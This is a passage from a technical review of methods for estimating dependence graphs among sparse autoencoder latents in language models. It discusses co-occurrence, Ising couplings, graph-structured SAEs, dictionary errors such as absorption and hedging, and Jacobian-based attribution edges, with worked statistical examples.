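A more relevant control would keep the hidden common causes and remove only the direct links between latents. An analyst could fit a model in which a limited number of hidden variables explain all the dependence among the latents, generate artificial latents from it, and run the same procedure on them. The number of edges found would show how much of the graph such variables could explain. That number would depend on how many hidden variables the model had, because a model with one for every pair of latents could reproduce any positive edge.

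*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, presented at ICML in 2026, extends the approach by replacing the correlation screen with one based on support, the set of inputs on which a latent is active. It again uses resampling to calibrate the edges against a null. The data were general web text and a biology corpus from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The graphs were sparse, stable and modular, and many neighbourhoods linked latents with related meanings. Some structure appeared in both corpora and some in only one. Choosing a corpus is a form of conditioning, so the graphs can differ without either being wrong.

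Neither raw correlations nor similarities between decoder directions explained these graphs well. The regressions therefore did more than reproduce the correlations, but they can remove only indirect dependence that runs through recorded latents. The graphs may still contain fill-in, since fill-in need not match raw correlations either.

### Arrows from a linear model

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) estimated graphs with directed edges in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*. They trained a small SAE with 256 latents on layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium and averaged the activations over each prompt, using 300 prompts from each of three reasoning benchmarks. They then kept the 64 most frequently active latents and fitted a linear model in which each latent is a weighted sum of others, with a penalty on cycles. An edge from i to j means that latent i has a nonzero weight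 in the equation for latent j. The three graphs, one per benchmark, have between 226 and 260 edges.

The direction of these arrows may reflect only the scale of the latents. Suppose two latents have mean squared values a and b, and let r be their correlation, computed without subtracting the means. An arrow from the first to the second leaves a total squared error of a + b(1 − r²), and the opposite arrow leaves b + a(1 − r²). The difference is r²(a − b). If we ignore the penalties, the arrow therefore always points from the latent with the smaller mean square to the one with the larger, so doubling the values of one latent could reverse it.

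Meherab and colleagues evaluate the graphs with a "causal fidelity score", which compares the effect of removing well-connected latents with that of removing random ones. Their graphs score 5.65, compared with about 1 for random selection. However, the calculation only sets a latent to zero in the fitted equations and doesn't change anything inside GPT-2. The effect on another latent is just the learned weight between the two times the removed latent's activity. Latents with no outgoing edges have no effect by definition, so almost any graph with a few hubs would score above 1.

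Another problem is that the training objective penalises covariance between latents, and so suppresses some of the dependence the graph is supposed to describe.

### Couplings between binarised latents

Bhalla and colleagues avoid the Gaussian assumption by fitting an Ising model to the latents' on/off states. An edge is a nonzero coupling between two latents, which means they are dependent given all the other latents.

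They use these couplings to find groups of latents that jointly represent one continuous concept, such as temperature or the day of the week. The signs of the couplings show how the SAE divides up the concept. If the same few latents are active for every value, their couplings are mostly positive. If the SAE has one latent for Monday, another for Tuesday and so on, these latents are mutually exclusive and their couplings are negative. A mixture of signs suggests that many partly redundant latents represent the concept together. Because couplings within a group can have either sign, the method looks for communities in their absolute values.

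The artificial benchmark contains 48 known shapes, six versions each of circles, spheres, spirals and five other types. Each shape lies in its own randomly chosen subspace of a 128-dimensional space, and every data point is the sum of points from four randomly chosen shapes. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and different numbers of active latents. They fitted the couplings by penalised logistic regression, divided the latents into communities, and checked that each community's values were low-dimensional. The communities were clearest with about 8 to 16 active latents. Different shapes shared latents when fewer were active, and the communities broke into fragments when more were active.

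This is good evidence that couplings can recover groups, but it doesn't test the main reason for preferring them to co-activation. The researchers wanted couplings to separate latents that represent the same concept from latents for different concepts that often occur together. In the benchmark, no two shapes tend to occur together. When one shape is active, any other given shape is active with probability 3/47, slightly below its overall rate of 4/48.

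The TopK encoder also makes the exact conditional-independence graph uninformative. Because exactly k latents are always active, an edge connects any two latents that can swap which one is active while the others stay fixed. The theorem that links zero couplings to conditional independence doesn't apply, because it requires every combination of states to have a positive probability. The clear groups probably depend on the penalty, which discourages giving every pair a strong negative coupling.

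For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers used a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents at layer 19. BatchTopK fixes the number of active latents only on average over a batch, which largely avoids this problem. The communities included known groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts.

The researchers also compared five measures of how closely two latents are related. They took three latents each for colours, days and temperature, and checked whether each measure separated the three groups. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one latent is active when the other is) separated them most clearly. The cosine between decoder directions and the correlation of activation strengths both failed to separate them. The test was very small, with only nine latents, but it gave no sign that conditioning on the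 other latents improved the grouping.

Hidden variables do little harm here. The latents for Monday to Sunday depend on one another because they all respond to an unrecorded variable, the day that the text mentions. The edges this variable creates would be fill-in if the graph were meant to show direct links between separate features, but the method should find them if the goal is to identify the latents that represent "day of the week".

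Even so, the researchers call recovering these groups after training "possible but unreliable". Many latents respond to values of more than one concept, which makes the boundaries between communities less clear.

### Counting which latents are active together

Most other feature graphs use co-occurrence, which measures marginal dependence at best. A count of how often latents i and j are both active doesn't condition on any other latent, so it combines the direct and indirect links between them.

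Some measures don't separate dependence from frequency. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of text units in which both latents are active divided by the number in which at least one is. For two independent latents that are each active in a share p of the units, the index is p/(2 − p), or 0.82 when p is 0.9. Two latents that are each active in 1% of units, but occur together twenty times as often as chance predicts, have an index of only 0.11.

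The size of the unit matters for the same reason. Winnicki and colleagues build graphs for sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters of a biology textbook, and count a latent as present in a larger unit if it is active in any of its sentences. Two independent latents that are each active in a random 5% of sentences would have an index of 0.03 for sentences, 0.13 for five-sentence paragraphs and 0.99 for hundred-sentence chapters.

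Winnicki and colleagues reduce this problem by filtering the latents before building the graph. They compare the biology textbook with books on history and geology, and keep latents that represent distinctive biological concepts. In the resulting graph, latents from the same chapter lie close together, and some latents bridge neighbouring topics. The filter is partly responsible for this result, because one of its criteria is whether a latent is concentrated in particular chapters or subchapters. The researchers acknowledge this, though they did not use the chapter labels to arrange the graph.

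O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, look for "families" of latents, each with a broad parent and several specific children. Their SAEs take as input embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts in astronomy and computer science, with one vector per abstract. They divide the co-occurrence count of two latents by the frequency of one of them, drop weak links, and keep the cycle-free set of links with the greatest total weight. They point each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one.

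This tree's weights are normalised counts. If they were the mutual information between latents, the tree would be the best-fitting tree-shaped graphical model of the latents' on/off states, but with counts it can't be interpreted that way. The hierarchy is also partly a result of the method, since a tree can't contain cycles and frequency alone sets the direction of its edges.

In the astronomy families, parents and children occurred together roughly 7 to 12 times as often as children did with each other. In computer science, the ratio was between 1.2 and 3.5. Such ratios can also arise because parents are active more often than children. For example, if a parent is active on 5% of abstracts, each child is active on 0.5%, and all of them are independent, the ratio is 10.

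Rare co-occurrence between siblings can indicate a conditional edge. Suppose "poodle" and "beagle" are each active on a tenth of the texts about dogs and never together. A co-occurrence graph has no edge between them. But among texts about dogs, knowing that "poodle" is active lowers the probability of "beagle" from 10% to zero, so the conditional-independence graph joins them. The artificial data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can include such mutually exclusive siblings.

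Using covariance instead of co-occurrence counts may change little. *PolySAE* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between the two for latents of an ordinary SAE.

Co-occurrence is a more natural way to find broad groups. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) recorded which of about 16,000 latents in Gemma 2 2B were active in the same 256-token blocks, across 50,000 documents. Dividing the latents into two clusters separated code and mathematics from English text. Using three clusters also separated short messages and dialogue from long scientific papers within the English group.

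These clusters also matched the geometry of the decoder directions. The match was 954 standard deviations better than with shuffled cluster labels, and a classifier that predicted the cluster from a latent's direction beat one given random directions by 74 standard deviations. Chance therefore can't explain the match, but the agreement may still be modest, because with thousands of latents even modest agreement can be many standard deviations from chance. The result also doesn't show which latents depend directly on each other, though the claim about clusters doesn't require that.

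### Testing modules by intervention

An intervention can show whether a group of latents affects the network's output, no matter how researchers found the group. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested groups of latents in Gemma 2 2B this way in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. To find the groups, they took the most active latents at each token of a short prompt, such as a question about China's capital, and joined latents in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt correlated above 0.9. They then removed latents that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text and treated each connected component of the resulting graph as a possible module.

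Two latents can share an edge in this graph for trivial reasons. The example prompts are about 30 tokens long, and if two latents are active only on the token "China", their correlation is exactly 1, whatever else they represent. Adjacent layers also carry much of the same information, so an edge can connect a feature to its copy in the next layer.

Usually only two or three modules per prompt had a large effect when switched off. The researchers picked out modules for concepts (China, Nigeria) and relations (capital city, language), partly by hand. They then switched off a module that matched the question and amplified another. For example, if they replaced the China module with the Nigeria module, the model should answer a question about China's language with "English". The table shows how often such replacements produced the intended answer on prompts with new wording.

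| Task | Replace the concept | Replace the relation | Replace both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

On country facts, using only the most influential latent for each concept and relation gave 83%, 83% and 75%. Whole modules worked better, though part of the gain could come from changing more latents at once. A comparison with random groups of the same size would help test this.

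The modules were also fairly specific. With country modules switched off, the model still answered all the unrelated country questions and 93% of the translation questions correctly. The verb modules were less specific, and switching them off lowered accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three tasks.

O'Neill and colleagues found less benefit from grouping latents when they used them to adjust literature searches. Changing a whole family of latents was about as accurate as changing one, and it worked better than rewriting the query in words only when the aim was to play down a topic. They suggest that emphasising a general concept doesn't require activating all the more specific concepts under it.

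None of these experiments tests an edge, because switching off a whole module shows the combined effect of its latents but not whether one influences another. To test an edge, researchers would have to change one latent and measure the response of the other. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads: Co-activation Proposes, Ablation Disposes* (2026) applies the Ising approach to attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. It counts each head as active on half of the examples, so differences in how often heads are active can't affect the couplings.

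### Autoencoders with a built-in graph

Other researchers make the graph part of the SAE. The edges still need checking, because training can produce a graph even if the network lacks the corresponding structure.

Several designs arrange latents in trees, where a child should be active only when its parent is. *Tree SAE* (2026) argues that this condition is necessary but not sufficient. A latent active on 95% of tokens would also be active on about 95% of the tokens where any unrelated latent is active, so very frequent latents tend to become parents of everything. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) found a related failure in a hierarchical SAE for images. Parents and children were consistently active together, but the parents were typically more specific than their children.

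Some built-in graphs don't describe dependence between latents. In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, Yeon, Cinus and colleagues smooth the decoder directions using a graph linking neurons that are active together. PolySAE adds terms to the decoder for combinations of latents. A strong term for two latents means that together they contribute something to the activations that neither contributes alone, which can happen even if the latents are independent.

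The most ambitious design is the adaptive graph SAE, published in September 2026. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, allow each latent to have no parents, one parent or several. They choose all of a latent's parents together, using three main criteria:

- When the child is active, all its parents usually are too.
- The child's contribution to the activations resembles the sum of its parents' contributions.
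- Adding the child improves the reconstruction beyond what the parents achieve alone.

A proposed set of parents must also fit better than its subsets and other alternatives. The graph then guides further training of the SAE, which leads to a new graph, and the process repeats until both stabilize.

An edge therefore means that two latents have nested activity and overlapping directions. A child whose direction is perpendicular to its parents' directions scores zero or less on the second criterion, however strongly it depends on them. Two parents of the same child may also have no edge between them, although a conditional-independence graph would generally join them.

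Shen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. It found all 24 features and the correct parents for each. It also rejected all 32 decoys, which included correlated features and grandparents. Two tree-based SAEs each found the parents of only two of the eight single-parent features. An ordinary SAE recovered all 24 features but learned no graph, so a method can find the right features without finding how they are related.

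On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the method produced a dictionary of 30,720 latents. About 65% had no relations, 5,421 had one parent and 1,670 had several. Shen and colleagues tested samples of these relations on new data. They checked whether the child still depended on its parents, whether it added information beyond them, and whether a language model, given the latents' descriptions, judged that the relation made sense. The comparison below is with a graph fitted to an ordinary SAE after training.

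| Test | Adaptive graph SAE: one parent | Adaptive graph SAE: several | Ordinary SAE: one parent | Ordinary SAE: several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence holds on new data | 99.8% | 97.0% | 71.5% | 32.6% |
| Child adds information | 97.0% | 91.9% | 75.5% | 65.8% |
| Relation makes sense | 76.9% | 75.0% | 69.1% | 58.3% |

All three tests were passed by 69.6% of the adaptive graph SAE's relations, compared with 40.6% for the ordinary SAE and 51.1% for the best tree-based one. Its large lead on the first two tests is unsurprising, because they measure properties much like those the method trains for. The test of meaning is more independent, and the lead on it is smaller, at 8 percentage points for single parents and 17 for several parents.

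In one relation the method found, a latent for appellants in court cases has three parents: latents for appeals to higher courts, forms of the word "appeal", and parties to a lawsuit. All three parents were active on 442 of the 484 tokens where the child was active. The child was active on 99% of the tokens where all three parents were (442 of 448), but on at most 38% of the tokens where any given parent was.

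A missing feature could still produce a false edge that passes every test. Suppose the dictionary has latents for "animal" and "golden retriever" but none for "dog". "Animal" is active whenever "golden retriever" is, the more specific latent adds information, and the relation makes sense. But the two features are linked through "dog", so a direct edge between them would be false. The experiment on artificial data did not test this case, because the SAE recovered every feature. The method adds latents where it finds persistent reconstruction errors, which might restore "dog", but only if its absence causes such an error.

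Shen and colleagues also intervened on the network. For each letter of the alphabet, they added or removed the latent that best indicated that a word starts with that letter. The effects were 14% and 21% larger than with an ordinary SAE. This suggests that the training improved the latents, but it doesn't test the graph, since no experiment changed a parent to see how its child responded.

### Claims about edges and claims about modules

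Whether these graphs need to capture true conditional independence depends on what researchers want to conclude from them. An edge in the Gemma 2 27B graph shows a direct link between two features only if no missing variable connects them and the latents match the features well enough. The same conditions apply to the sign and strength of a coupling. Telling a parent from a grandparent in the adaptive graph also requires the features in between to be present. A causal arrow requires more, because even a perfect conditional-independence graph doesn't show which of two features influences the other.

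A claim that certain latents form a module can be true even if many of the edges between them are false. If a missing "day of the week" feature creates edges among seven latents, those edges are wrong as direct links, but the latents do belong together. As shown earlier, dropping variables never joins groups that were unconnected in the full graph. Estimation can still join them, and the consistency result in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* controls the probability of this error.

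Modules may also be more reproducible than edges. Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs for the same model and found that individual latents matched poorly, but the latents' joint responses to a given concept were very similar. An edge between two latents may therefore have no counterpart in another SAE, even if both SAEs represent the same concepts.

When the missing variable is broad, such as a topic like law or programming, fill-in can still connect many smaller modules and make them look like one. The component of 98 latents in the Gemma 2 27B graph might have formed this way. To identify separate modules, researchers then need to remove such broad influences, for instance by comparing texts on the same topic, but they don't need to get every edge right.

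Claims about what a module does depend even less on the graph. Deng and colleagues changed a group of latents and made the model answer a question about China as if it were about Nigeria. That result would stand even if every edge within the group were indirect.

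## How errors in the learned dictionary change the graph

The graphs in the previous section describe features only as accurately as the SAE latents do. An SAE can miss a feature, merge two features, split one feature into several latents, or let a specific latent absorb part of a general one. These errors change the graph in different ways, and an analyst can test for some of them.

### Missing features

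A feature without a latent acts as a hidden variable and adds edges between its neighbours. The SAE's reconstruction error gives a rough idea of how much is missing. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs of different widths (numbers of latents) on layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For an SAE with W latents, the share of variance left unexplained was about

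0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317).

An SAE with 16,384 latents leaves 31% of the variance unexplained, and one with about a million leaves 22%. Engels and colleagues attribute only the part that shrinks with width to absent features, which is 12.5% of the variance for the smaller SAE and 3.3% for the larger one. The remaining 18.6% would persist at any width if the trend continues. A linear function of the activations can predict about a third of this remainder, and the rest is nonlinear error.

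These percentages are a poor guide to how many features are missing. In an easier version of the test by Korznikov and colleagues, where no feature was rarer than the others, three of the four SAE designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Fill-in also depends on a missing feature's links to the recorded ones, not on how much variance it adds to the activations. A rare "dog" feature might account for a tiny part of the error but create ten false edges among five breed features.

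Training a wider SAE may not remove these edges. Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. If both lack the same features, both graphs can contain the same false edges.

The predictable part of the error might be more useful. A linear function of the activations explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. An analyst could add the main directions of the predictable error to the regressions as extra variables, which might remove some fill-in. But each direction probably mixes several features, and conditioning on mixtures creates new dependence.

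### Merged features

An SAE with too few latents may also blend a missing feature into the latent for a correlated one. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, demonstrated this with a single-latent SAE and two artificial features in perpendicular directions. The latent mainly represented the first feature, which was active on 25% of inputs. What else it contained depended on how the second feature was related to the first:

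| When the second feature is active | What the latent also contains |
|---|---|
| Independently of the first | nothing |
| Only when the first is active | some of the second, about a quarter as much as of the first |
| More often when the first is active | some of the second, unless the sparsity penalty is high |
| Less often when the first is active | a negative amount of the second, even with a high penalty |

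This happens because, when only one latent is available for two correlated features, reconstructing both imperfectly gives a lower squared error than reconstructing one perfectly and ignoring the other.

A latent that merges two features inherits the neighbours of both. In one example, Gaussian features with variance 1 form a chain P – F – G – Q, with correlations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6 along its links. The SAE has latents for P, F and Q but not for G, and the latent for F has the value F + 0.25G.

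1. Dropping G joins F to Q even if the latent for F is accurate. Their partial correlation is then 0.14.
2. The merged latent contains part of G, which raises its covariance with Q from 0.18 to 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.33. The partial correlation rises to 0.29.
3. An accurate latent for F would separate P from Q. But once the sum F + 0.25G is fixed, a higher F means a lower G, so P and Q become dependent. Their partial correlation is −0.09.

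Merging therefore doubled the strength of one indirect edge and added a spurious negative edge. If F and G were negatively correlated, the latent would contain a negative amount of G, and its link to Q would again be too strong.

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, added 64 latents and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, their directions should change along those of the new latents. They did, by more than along random directions. The effect was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer but still present with 65,536. In one case, a new latent responded to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along its direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets.

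### Too few active latents

The same mixing can occur in an SAE that has enough latents but activates too few of them at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated data from five features, two of them active on average. One feature was correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with two active latents per input learned the correct directions. The researchers then started a second SAE at the correct directions and trained it with an average of 1.8 active latents. Its latents moved away from those directions, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the feature correlated with them.

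In a larger test with 50 features, 11 were active on average. An SAE with only five active latents got every direction at least partly wrong, while one with 18 still learned many correctly. With five active latents, the wrong dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the true dictionary 4.88, so choosing SAEs by reconstruction would favour the wrong dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the true dictionary is not even a local optimum with too few active latents.

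Regression can partly undo this kind of mixing. If the shared feature has an accurate latent of its own, adding a multiple of that feature to the other latents changes only their links to it, not the partial correlations among them. Correlation graphs lack this protection, because latents that contain the same feature tend to correlate with one another.

In the tested layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, small sets of latents predicted labelled properties of text best when about 200 latents were active. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents. The SAE behind the Gemma 2 27B graph has about 134, but the best number for that model may be different.

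### Absorbed features

An earlier section showed why training can favour a "dog" latent that is inactive on golden retrievers. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One latent is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. The "short" latent had a large effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent.

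They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates how common it is, because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent replaces it. *SAEBench* (2025) extends the measure to partial absorption and to cases where several latents share the absorbed feature.

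Absorption can reverse the sign of a dependence. In one of Chanin and colleagues' artificial datasets, a general feature is active on 25% of inputs and a specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. The features correlate at +0.40. After absorption, their latents are never active together and correlate at −0.11.

It can also add edges to other features. Suppose "dog" and "golden retriever" have these frequencies, and "animal" is active on half of all inputs, including every input with a dog. If each variable is simply on or off, the absorbed "dog" latent equals "dog" minus "golden retriever". The partial correlations are:

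| | Animal and dog | Dog and golden retriever | Animal and golden retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| True features | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Latents after absorption | 0.54 | −0.27 | 0.33 |

The absorbed "dog" latent is inactive on golden retrievers, so conditioning on it no longer removes the dependence between "animal" and "golden retriever", and the graph gains a false edge between them. If absorption also made the "animal" latent inactive on dogs, all three latents would be mutually exclusive and every partial correlation would be negative.

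The "golden retriever" latent must supply the "dog" direction itself, so its decoder direction is similar to that of the "dog" latent, even though the two are never active together. A negative edge between latents with similar decoder directions is therefore a warning sign of absorption, although real siblings such as "poodle" and "beagle" can show the same pattern.

### Split and duplicated latents

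Chanin and colleagues also found an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. If a neighbour of the original "starts with L" feature responds equally to both cases, each latent has an edge to that neighbour. The graph then has two edges in place of one, plus a negative edge between the two latents.

Near-copies have the opposite effect, because each copy hides the other's edges. Suppose features F and Y each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The SAE has two latents for F, each equal to F plus independent noise of variance 0.05.

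1. With only one of the latents in the graph, its correlation with Y is 0.49.
2. With both, the covariance of the first latent and Y given the second is 0.5 − 0.5/1.05 = 0.024. The partial correlation is 0.09.
3. The two copies have a partial correlation of 0.94 with each other.

The true edge to Y has almost disappeared, and the strongest edge in the graph joins two versions of the same feature. A lasso regression may select whichever copy predicts Y slightly better in a given sample. Neither copy's edge to Y then looks stable across resamples, although the dependence on F is present in all of them. This may be one reason near-duplicate latents formed small, isolated components in the Gemma 2 27B graph. Averaging near-copies before estimating the graph would avoid the problem.

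### Independence assumptions in training

Training an SAE can be seen as searching for the most probable latents under a prior distribution. *Priors in time* points out that the sparsity penalty is a sum over tokens, so this prior treats the latents at different tokens as independent. But in the language models tested, activations at different tokens were far from independent, with those at up to 100 preceding tokens accounting for as much as 80% of the variance at the next token.

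The usual penalty on absolute values is also a sum over latents, so by the same argument it corresponds to a prior under which the latents at a single token are independent. Data can override this prior, and trained latents do depend on one another. But when several dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well, training favors the one with the lowest penalty, whether or not it preserves the true dependence.

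*Priors in time* also proves that a low limit on active latents can split up continuous concepts. If the activations vary locally in at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active latents, some nearby activations must use different sets of latents. The SAE then represents a smoothly changing concept with a series of latents that replace one another, which can create negative edges between them.

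Image models have a similar problem. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, show that shuffling the patches of an image does not change the SAE's training objective. Yet a patch's true neighbours predict its activations better than the same number of random patches from the same image. Ordinary SAEs often divide a region such as grass among several latents, each with gaps in its coverage. Such latents may exclude each other within a patch but occur together in the same image, so the sign of the edge between them depends on whether the analyst counts co-occurrence by patch or by image.

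Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, encourages neighbouring patches to share latents and has a separate component for local detail. It recovered known concepts better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 artificial settings, but these settings favoured it because the data had the kind of spatial structure that the method assumes. On the image model DINOv2, its latents also matched concepts better, but it reconstructed fine detail less accurately.

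### Features that occur together too often

How much dependence between features can an SAE tolerate? Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give a threshold for a training method that controls how often each latent is active by adjusting its bias. For every ordered pair of features, take the share of inputs with the first feature that also contain the second. Let ρ be the largest of these shares. For n features, the guarantee requires

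ρ ≪ 1/√n.

Identifying the features also requires that few are active on each input and that their directions are nearly perpendicular. Even then, the data can't always show whether something is one feature or several, because a dictionary that splits a feature can fit equally well.

In a simulation with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as ρ approached 1/√n, or about 6%. With 73,728 features, this threshold would be about 0.4%. Hierarchical features such as "golden retriever" and "dog" have a ρ of 100%, because every input with a golden retriever also contains a dog. Even two independent features exceed the threshold if one of them is active on more than 0.4% of inputs.

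This is a problem for feature graphs, because features with strong positive dependence usually occur together often. The guarantee therefore fails for many of the pairs an analyst would most want to join. However, Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem, discussed earlier, allows strongly correlated features as long as enough different combinations appear in the data.

### Latents that drop out in context

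Even a latent with a clear meaning may be inactive in contexts where its feature seems to be present. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this by adding up to five compatible adjectives to a noun, as in "shovel" and "yellow shovel", and recording which latents were active on the noun in 200 such sequences. Adding "yellow" should activate new latents without removing those for "shovel", and wide enough SAEs behaved this way on artificial data. In language models, typically 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents became inactive.

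Absorption alone probably doesn't explain the lost latents, because SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed similar losses. Part of the change may have happened in the network itself. In middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the network may have already used the information and stopped representing it. Most of these latents had inputs close to zero on the noun, which suggests that their features had faded rather than been suppressed by the adjective.

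Whatever its cause, dropout makes a latent worse at separating its neighbours. Suppose B is active on 20% of inputs. A and C are each active on half of those inputs, independently of each other, and never without B. A and C then have a partial correlation of zero controlling for B. If the latent for B is inactive on a random 40% of the inputs where B is present, the partial correlation rises to 0.27. Without any latent for B, it would be 0.44. If adjectives cause the dropout, the graph may also have a negative edge between "yellow" and "shovel", even though the two features can occur together.

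### Checks on an estimated graph

Comparing graphs from SAEs of different widths can reveal some of these errors. As an SAE gets wider, hedging gets weaker and absorption gets stronger, so an edge that changes sign with width probably comes from an error in the dictionary. Agreement between widths is weaker evidence that the edge is real, since large and small SAEs may miss the same features.

Training SAEs with different random seeds tests whether their latents are reproducible. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with three seeds and checked how many latents had a close match in every run. TopK SAEs were the least consistent, and those with the usual sparsity penalty were generally the most consistent. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features, so an SAE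 that performs well still needs this test.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest checking the number of active latents with the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions. Mixing the same features into many latents makes their directions more similar, which raises this average. In artificial data, the average was lowest at the correct number of active latents. In language models the minimum can be broad, so the measure is better for ruling out numbers that are clearly too low than for finding the best one.

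Artificial data allow a more direct test of the edges. The SynthSAEBench benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The dependence between them comes only from a hierarchy, mutual exclusion between siblings in it, and 25 shared random factors that are not themselves features. Any edge between features that are unrelated in the hierarchy is therefore fill-in from those factors or an estimation error. An analyst could estimate one graph from the true feature values and another from SAE latents. The first would show the errors due to the hidden factors and the estimator, and the difference between the two would show the effect of the dictionary.

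The second graph would probably be noticeably worse. On this benchmark, the best SAE's latents detected their matching features with an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no false alarms or misses. Classifiers trained on the true labels scored 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. An analyst of a real model could use such classifiers instead of latents as the graph's nodes for concepts with labelled examples.

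The true graph of a real model is unknown, but an analyst can still test how missing features change the estimated graph by hiding known latents. The analyst would estimate a graph over all the latents, delete a random 10% of them, and estimate the graph again from the rest. New edges among the remaining latents, beyond those that resampling alone produces, would be mostly fill-in. Deleting general latents such as "dog" would be a harsher test than deleting random ones. The features that the SAE missed are probably rarer than those it found, so the result would be only a rough guide to their effect on the graph.

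Deleting latents from the list does not change the directions of the others, so this test measures fill-in but not hedging. A new SAE trained with 10% fewer latents could absorb parts of the missing features into its directions. Comparing its graph with the one from deletion would give an estimate of how many more edges this merging adds, if the analyst first measures how much the graph varies between seeds.

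## Edges read from a network's computation

Most of the graphs so far describe how features vary together across many inputs. Edges can also show which features at earlier layers the network uses to compute a given feature. These edges have a direction, connect features at different layers, and come from weights, gradients or interventions instead of covariances. A graph of them is sparse in a different sense if each feature is computed from only a few earlier ones.

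### How to compute an edge

The simplest computed edge is a derivative. Given one SAE at one layer and another at the next, let D contain the first SAE's decoder directions as columns and E the second SAE's encoder directions as rows. Let J be the Jacobian of the network between the two layers, which contains the derivative of every activation at the second layer with respect to every activation at the first. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) defines the graph as the matrix EJD. Its entry in row j and column i is the rate at which the second encoder's score for latent j changes with the value of latent i in the first SAE.

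An analyst can also define an edge by an intervention. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) change an upstream latent, hold everything between it and a downstream latent at its original value to exclude indirect effects, and measure how the resulting change in the downstream latent affects the network's output. They approximate this with gradients because running a separate intervention for every pair would take too long. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also excludes indirect effects, but between small components of the weight matrices, by blocking gradients through every component except the source. As with conditional independence, whether an effect counts as direct depends on which nodes are in the graph.

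The Jacobian of a nonlinear network changes from input to input, so these graphs usually describe a single prompt. Winnicki and colleagues therefore build two graphs from a transcoder, a model that approximates one of the network's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) using a wide hidden layer in which few units are active at once. An edge joins an earlier SAE latent to a later one if some transcoder unit reads from the first and writes to the second. One graph contains possible pathways, and the other contains only those active in a chosen passage. Winnicki and colleagues stress that neither graph measures the same thing as their co-occurrence graph.

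### Sparse computation with dense dependence

A layer can be very sparsely computed and still have a complete conditional-independence graph. Suppose one layer has independent features z₁, z₂ and so on, each with variance 1, and the next layer computes yᵢ = zᵢ + zᵢ₊₁. Each new feature reads only two earlier ones. For three such features, the covariance and precision matrices are

```
         y1   y2   y3                y1      y2      y3
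    y1    2    1    0           y1   0.75   −0.5    0.25
Σ = y2    1    2    1       K = y2  −0.5     1     −0.5
    y3    0    1    2           y3   0.25   −0.5    0.75
```

The first two features both take z₂ as an input, so they are dependent once the earlier layer is left out. The first and third share no inputs and are independent, but their partial correlation given y₂ is −1/3. When y₂ = z₂ + z₃ is fixed, a higher z₂ means a lower z₃, so y₁, which contains z₂, tends to be higher when y₃, which contains z₃, is lower.

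The same happens with more features. A hundred features need only 200 connections to the earlier layer, but their graph has all 4,950 possible edges. Some edges between distant features are strong. For example, the 25th and 75th features have a partial correlation of −0.34.

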